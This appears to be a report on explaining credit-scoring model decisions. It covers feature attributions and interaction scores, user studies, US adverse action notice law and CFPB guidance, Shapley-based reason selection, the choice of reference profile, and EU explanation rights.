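Overall, people can use attributions to see which features had the largest scores for one prediction, and some can add those scores up. But they usually want to know something else. In the online Navigator study, 77.5 per cent of the questions that participants typed were about something the explanation could not show. Among participants who saw SHAP values, the most common of these questions was what to change.

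None of these studies was designed to test doctors treating patients. A clinician's training might help them notice an implausible score, or it might make it easier for them to think of a medical reason for it. The health-risk study by Xuan and colleagues cannot settle this because its participants were lay people.

### Would interaction scores fill the gap?

A supporter of interaction scores could argue that people guess because single-feature scores leave out what they need. The borrower wants to know whether one correction would be enough, the SHAP chart does not say, and so the borrower invents an answer. An interaction explanation contains that answer. This argument is right about one of the things people guess at, but it does not cover the others:

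| What people try to work out | Would pair scores show it? |
|---|---|
| Whether correcting one factor would be enough | Yes, if the correction returns the factor to its baseline value, the explanation includes all the relevant interactions and the reader adds the scores correctly |
| Whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the output | No |
| Which features matter most to the model in general | No |
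| Whether the same pattern holds for other people | No, although a large pair score is a hint that it may not |

The requirement that readers add the scores correctly is serious, because about half of a well-educated sample could not combine ordinary SHAP values. Even the six-feature credit model in the Navigator study would need 21 scores for a full explanation of order 2.

More scores might also make people more confident. In the fraud study, confidence was higher when explanations spread their total over more features. Every display had four bars, so the study did not test the effect of showing ten or twenty. Still, designers should not assume that a longer list will make readers more careful.

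On this evidence, adding raw pair scores to a chart for lay readers is more likely to create new misreadings than to remove old ones. The case for using interactions in the calculation without displaying them is much stronger. A lender's software could account for every joint effect, answer the borrower's question and state the answer's limits, as the Navigator does: "Correcting your credit history alone would lower your risk score by 4 points. This does not tell you what a smaller improvement would do."

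## Loan refusals and other decisions that must be explained by law

American lenders must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, and those must be the real reasons. They do not have to say what a correction would achieve. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which sets out how lenders must comply with it. Lawyers call the statement of reasons an adverse action notice. Lenders must also give one when they end an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit.

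When Congress extended the Act in 1976, it aimed to reduce discrimination and to educate applicants. Shanklin and colleagues cite a Senate report which argued that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. On the educational aim, Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history that mentions applicants who would benefit from learning that they had lived in the area too briefly, had recently changed jobs or already owed too much. A notice that omits the factor most worth correcting does little to serve that aim, even if every reason in it is true.

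### What the notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, gives the details in an official interpretation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system must:

- give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored"
- include every factor that was a principal reason
- name the actual factor even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness, such as the age of a car

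The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

An interaction is part of how a factor counted, so the lender may leave it out of the explanation. But interactions also affect which factors were the principal reasons for the decision, and the lender must disclose those reasons.

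A model's attributions may explain only part of the decision. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the application, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and the employee decides, the reasons must come from both stages.

The CFPB does not require any one method of selecting reasons, but it describes two that are acceptable. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and name the factors with the largest shortfalls. One uses the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants. The two can give different reasons. In this invented scorecard, more points are better:

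| | Length of history | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 12 |
| Average among applicants at or just above the pass mark | 25 | 20 |
| Average among all applicants | 30 | 38 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant falls short by 15 points on history and 8 on utilization, but compared with everyone, the shortfall is larger on utilization (26 points) than on history (20).

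Both methods assume that each factor has a separate score. In the original loan model, a short history adds 4 to the log-odds of default if utilization is high and nothing if utilization is low, so a short history has no separate score to compare with an average. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two examples, but it is unclear what those results would be for a model with strong interactions.

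### Recent changes to the rules

The CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even if their complex algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed whether lenders that use AI may rely on the CFPB's sample checklist when the reasons on it do not match the real ones.

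The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the CFPB was still reviewing its guidance. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes in its summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the agency did not question any document's content. The withdrawal left the Act and the official interpretation unchanged, so lenders must still give accurate reasons.

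In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that changed other parts of Regulation B. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on protected groups. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB still lists adverse action notices among the regulation's topics, and Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule kept the duty to give them. The rule also kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

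A separate rule in May 2026 dropped refusal reasons from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. Outside auditors could have used that information to compare the reasons different lenders give.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a way to select reasons when the model has interactions. All of them worked at Wells Fargo, a large US bank that later filed a patent application for the procedure. The lender:

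1. groups features that measure much the same thing, such as three records of late payments, into one factor
2. chooses a reference profile that the model would approve
3. subtracts the reference's log-odds of default from the applicant's
4. divides the difference among the factors with Shapley values, using the reference as the baseline
5. names the factors with the largest Shapley values

The calculation takes 2ᵐ runs of the model for m factors, which is only 32 runs for five factors.

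Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. They trained a neural network on ten features and refused anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 25 per cent. Their reference profile had the 75th-percentile value of every feature and a default probability of 1.6 per cent. For an applicant with a probability of 29.4 per cent, the five factors had these contributions:

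| Factor | Contribution to log-odds | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 59.4% |
| Recent inquiries | 1.173 | 36.2% |
| Balances | 0.126 | 3.9% |
| Utilization | 0.018 | 0.5% |
| Late payments | 0 | 0% |

A two-reason notice would list the credit history and the inquiries. This result is clear, but it is a weak test of interactions because the only ones Nair and colleagues show are between two measures of utilization and between two measures of debt, and the grouping merges the features in each pair.

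Grouping features also affects the scores. For a second applicant, grouping the other features raised the contribution of credit history from 1.565 to 1.785, although credit history was a separate factor both times. With exact Shapley values, this can happen only if the model has joint effects that involve credit history and at least two features from the same group.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the related point that a group's Shapley value does not generally equal the sum of its members' values. Under the rule that adds 6 points only when all four adverse factors are present, each factor has a Shapley value of 1.5. If the lender merges short history and high utilization into one factor, the 6 points are split equally among three factors, and the merged factor gets 2 points instead of the 3 its members had together. The lender's choice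 of groups can therefore change the order of the reasons.

A group may also be too vague for a notice. The same paper gives the example of a group for revolving credit, such as credit cards. A high contribution from this group does not show whether the problem is high utilization, a high balance or a low credit limit.

### The notice for the loan model

Shanklin and colleagues apply the procedure to the original loan model, using a reference profile with no adverse factors. A two-reason notice lists the delinquency, which contributes 3, and the inquiries, which contribute 2.5. It omits the short history and high utilization, which contribute 2 each.

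Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose total is above 6. The applicant's total is 9.5, and correcting one factor would have these results:

| Factor corrected | Contribution | New total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 5.5 | Approve |
| High utilization | 2 | 5.5 | Approve |
| Delinquency | 3 | 6.5 | Refuse |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 7 | Refuse |

The notice omits the two factors that would each change the decision if corrected alone, and names the two that would not. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the utilization entry were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though that error alone would have caused the refusal.

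The lender could instead rank the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. Here the notice would list short history and high utilization, which is what the applicant needs. But this ranking fails if either factor alone triggers the penalty. Correcting one then changes nothing, so both score 0, and the notice goes back to listing the delinquency and the inquiries and omits the penalty of 4, the largest in the model.

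A reasonable argument for the Shapley ranking is that it divides a joint effect, which avoids counting the full 4 points once for the history and again for utilization. Shanklin and colleagues reply that this justifies the ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference from the reference, and the regulation doesn't require that meaning. They also accept that the aim of helping applicants improve doesn't provide a complete rule to replace the Shapley ranking.

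A longer notice would solve the problem in this example, because there are only four adverse factors and the CFPB does not discourage listing four reasons. With ten factors, the lender would again have to leave some out, and which ones would depend on the ranking.

### Would an interaction score improve the notice?

Interaction scores could improve the selection, but the lender shouldn't simply list the highest ones. In the original model, the order-2 explanation scores the combination of short history and high utilization at 4, the delinquency at 3 and the inquiries at 2.5. A two-reason notice based on these scores would name the combination and the delinquency, which is a clear improvement.

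If either factor triggers the penalty, the scores are 4 for the history, 4 for utilization and −4 for the pair. A notice based on the two highest scores would name the right factors but leave out the −4, because a negative score doesn't look like a reason for refusal. An applicant could easily conclude, mistakenly, that fixing only one of them would help.

A better method is to treat the interacting pair as one factor, in the same way that Nair and colleagues treat correlated features. The pair then has a contribution of 4 under both rules and comes first on the notice. To find out what to tell the applicant about it, the lender runs the model twice more, correcting one of the two factors each time. The reason could then read:

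| How the penalty works | Reason on the notice |
|---|---|
| It needs both factors | "Short credit history combined with high card balances. Correcting either one would remove this problem." |
| Either factor triggers it | "Short credit history and high card balances. Either one is enough to count against you, so both would need to improve." |

The applicant never sees the interaction scores. The lender uses them only to find pairs of factors that it should merge, which would be useful in a model with many factors. It would still need to check the pairs against more than one baseline, because a different baseline can make an interaction disappear.

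The standard form has room for a reason that combines two facts about the application. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains a sample notice with 23 reasons to tick and a line for "Other, specify". Two of the listed reasons already combine facts in this way, without numbers or technical terms: "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income".

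High utilization is not on the list, so a lender whose model uses it would have to add it or write it under "Other". The CFPB does not allow lenders to just tick the closest reason. It also expects a lender that considers two factors separately to disclose them separately where appropriate, so a joint reason should name both factors rather than use a vague label such as "credit profile". The official interpretation doesn't discuss interactions. A cautious lender might list the two factors on separate lines and add a sentence about how they combine.

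The law does not require that extra sentence. Some lenders may avoid it because applicants could read it as a promise of approval, although the wording above means only that one problem would go away.

### Choosing the approved reference

Nair and colleagues' procedure works with any approved reference. They suggest that a lender could use a profile with favourable values, the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, or the closest boundary point the applicant could reach by changing only some features, such as those easiest to improve. They see two difficulties with using the closest point. The boundary is itself an estimate, and a reference that differs for every applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

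Their own example shows what can go wrong when an applicant is compared with a favourable profile. The applicant had a 29.4 per cent probability of default, only 0.22 log-odds points above the approval limit, but the explanation divides up the whole 3.24-point difference between the applicant and a much stronger profile. About 93 per cent of that difference lies beyond the limit, so the applicant did not need to close that part of it to get the card.

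Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. The first of the CFPB's example methods also uses people at or just above the threshold. A close reference would also be more useful to an applicant who wants to qualify next time.

In the loan model, changing the reference can change the whole notice. The lender would approve all of these profiles, since none has a total above 6:

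| Adverse factors in the reference profile | Its total | Reasons on a two-reason notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Delinquency (3), inquiries (2.5) |
| Short history, high utilization | 4 | Delinquency (3), inquiries (2.5) |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | Short history (2), high utilization (2) |
| Short history, delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | High utilization (4) |
| High utilization, delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | Short history (4) |

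The last three profiles are closest to the limit. Averaging the contributions over them gives short history and high utilization 2 each and the other factors 0. The notice would name the two factors that could change the decision on their own, without any interaction score.

This doesn't work for every limit. If the lender refused anyone above 4.5, the closest approved profile would be the one with a short history and high utilization, and the lender would again list the delinquency and the inquiries in the notice. No single correction would be enough, but the applicant still wouldn't learn from the notice that correcting utilization would remove the most points.

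A threshold reference can also turn a reason for refusal into a point in the applicant's favour. Take the earlier model in which part of the log-odds is 2 × utilization × inquiries, and the applicant has 60 per cent utilization and five inquiries. For a product of this kind, Nair and colleagues' formula multiplies the change in one feature by the average of the other feature's two values:

| Reference | Contribution of utilization | Contribution of inquiries |
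|---|---|---|
| 20% utilization, one inquiry | 2 × 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 | 2 × 4 × 0.4 = 3.2 |
| 80% utilization, one inquiry | 2 × (−0.2) × 3 = −1.2 | 2 × 4 × 0.7 = 5.6 |

With the favourable profile, the lender would give high utilization as a reason. With the just-qualified profile, it would not.

The freedom to choose a reference is a risk when the lender and the applicant have opposing interests. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Bordt and colleagues, who warn that providers can use the ambiguity of such explanations to choose ones that are hard to contest. A lender with unreliable utilization data could choose a reference that puts a well-documented delinquency on the notice instead of utilization. The contributions would all be correct for that reference and would add up exactly. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence* notes, an exact sum doesn't show that the reference was appropriate.

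A lender that averages over many people near the pass mark has less room to choose than one that picks a single profile, but it still has to decide whom to include. A regulator could require lenders to fix the reference rule before they receive any applications and to use it for everyone. An auditor could then recalculate the reasons in a sample of notices with a second defensible reference and count how many change. Lenders that ranked reasons by interaction scores would also have to fix the interaction index and its order in advance, because both can change the ranking.

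### Explanation rights in Europe

European law requires more than a list of factors, but people generally have to request the explanation. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data-protection law, entitles such a person to know.

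The court held that the customer had a right to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that explaining the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result could be sufficient. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

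The court's suggestion suits the loan model well, although the ruling does not require any particular method. Under the original rule, the lender could say that lower utilization alone would have removed 4 points. If either factor were enough to trigger the penalty, the lender would have to say that lower utilization alone would have changed nothing. The lender can get both statements by rerunning the model. A list of Shapley values would not distinguish the two cases.

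Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right for people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask the organization that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right can apply even when a person made the final decision. A refused borrower could use it because it covers credit scoring. Systems for detecting financial fraud are excluded, so a customer whose bank blocked a payment as suspected fraud probably could not use it. Most medical devices fall under a different part of the Act.

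Article 86 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, the earliest to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, so it is unclear whether the postponement covers it.

### What people say they want to know

Legal duties may not match what people want from an explanation. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people what information they wanted about AI systems. Of these, 250 were users, 94 built AI products and 56 worked in or advised on AI policy. The survey concerned generative AI, such as chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about credit decisions. Feature attributions were not among the 13 kinds of information that participants rated.

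Users, builders and policymakers all most wanted to know that a system was accurate and protected their privacy. Only 28 per cent of users felt current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of builders and 49 per cent of policymakers. The three groups rated the information as similarly important, but users were less likely to think it was available.

Users also wanted different information when more was at stake. They chose the three kinds of information they found most useful, first for an everyday question and then for a health question. The share who chose a statement of what the system should and should not be used for rose from 12 to 44 per cent. This is consistent with the Explanation Navigator experiment, in which people understood an explanation better after a chatbot told them what the explanation could not show. Plain-language explanations remained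 popular, and 66 per cent of users chose them for the health question.

Only 8 per cent of participants chose a way to challenge or correct the result. That figure is probably a poor guide to what refused borrowers would choose, because the participants were judging a chatbot's answer rather than a decision about themselves.

The results for technical documents are more relevant to interaction scores. Only 29 per cent of users had heard of or used system cards, which are documents that describe an AI system, its tests and its risks, compared with 73 per cent of builders. Users who knew about the cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100 on average, while builders rated it at 80. Smith and colleagues recommend keeping such documents but also presenting their content in forms that non-specialists can use. A lender could do the same by giving auditors the full interaction scores, with the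 index and the baseline, and giving applicants a sentence about what each correction would change.
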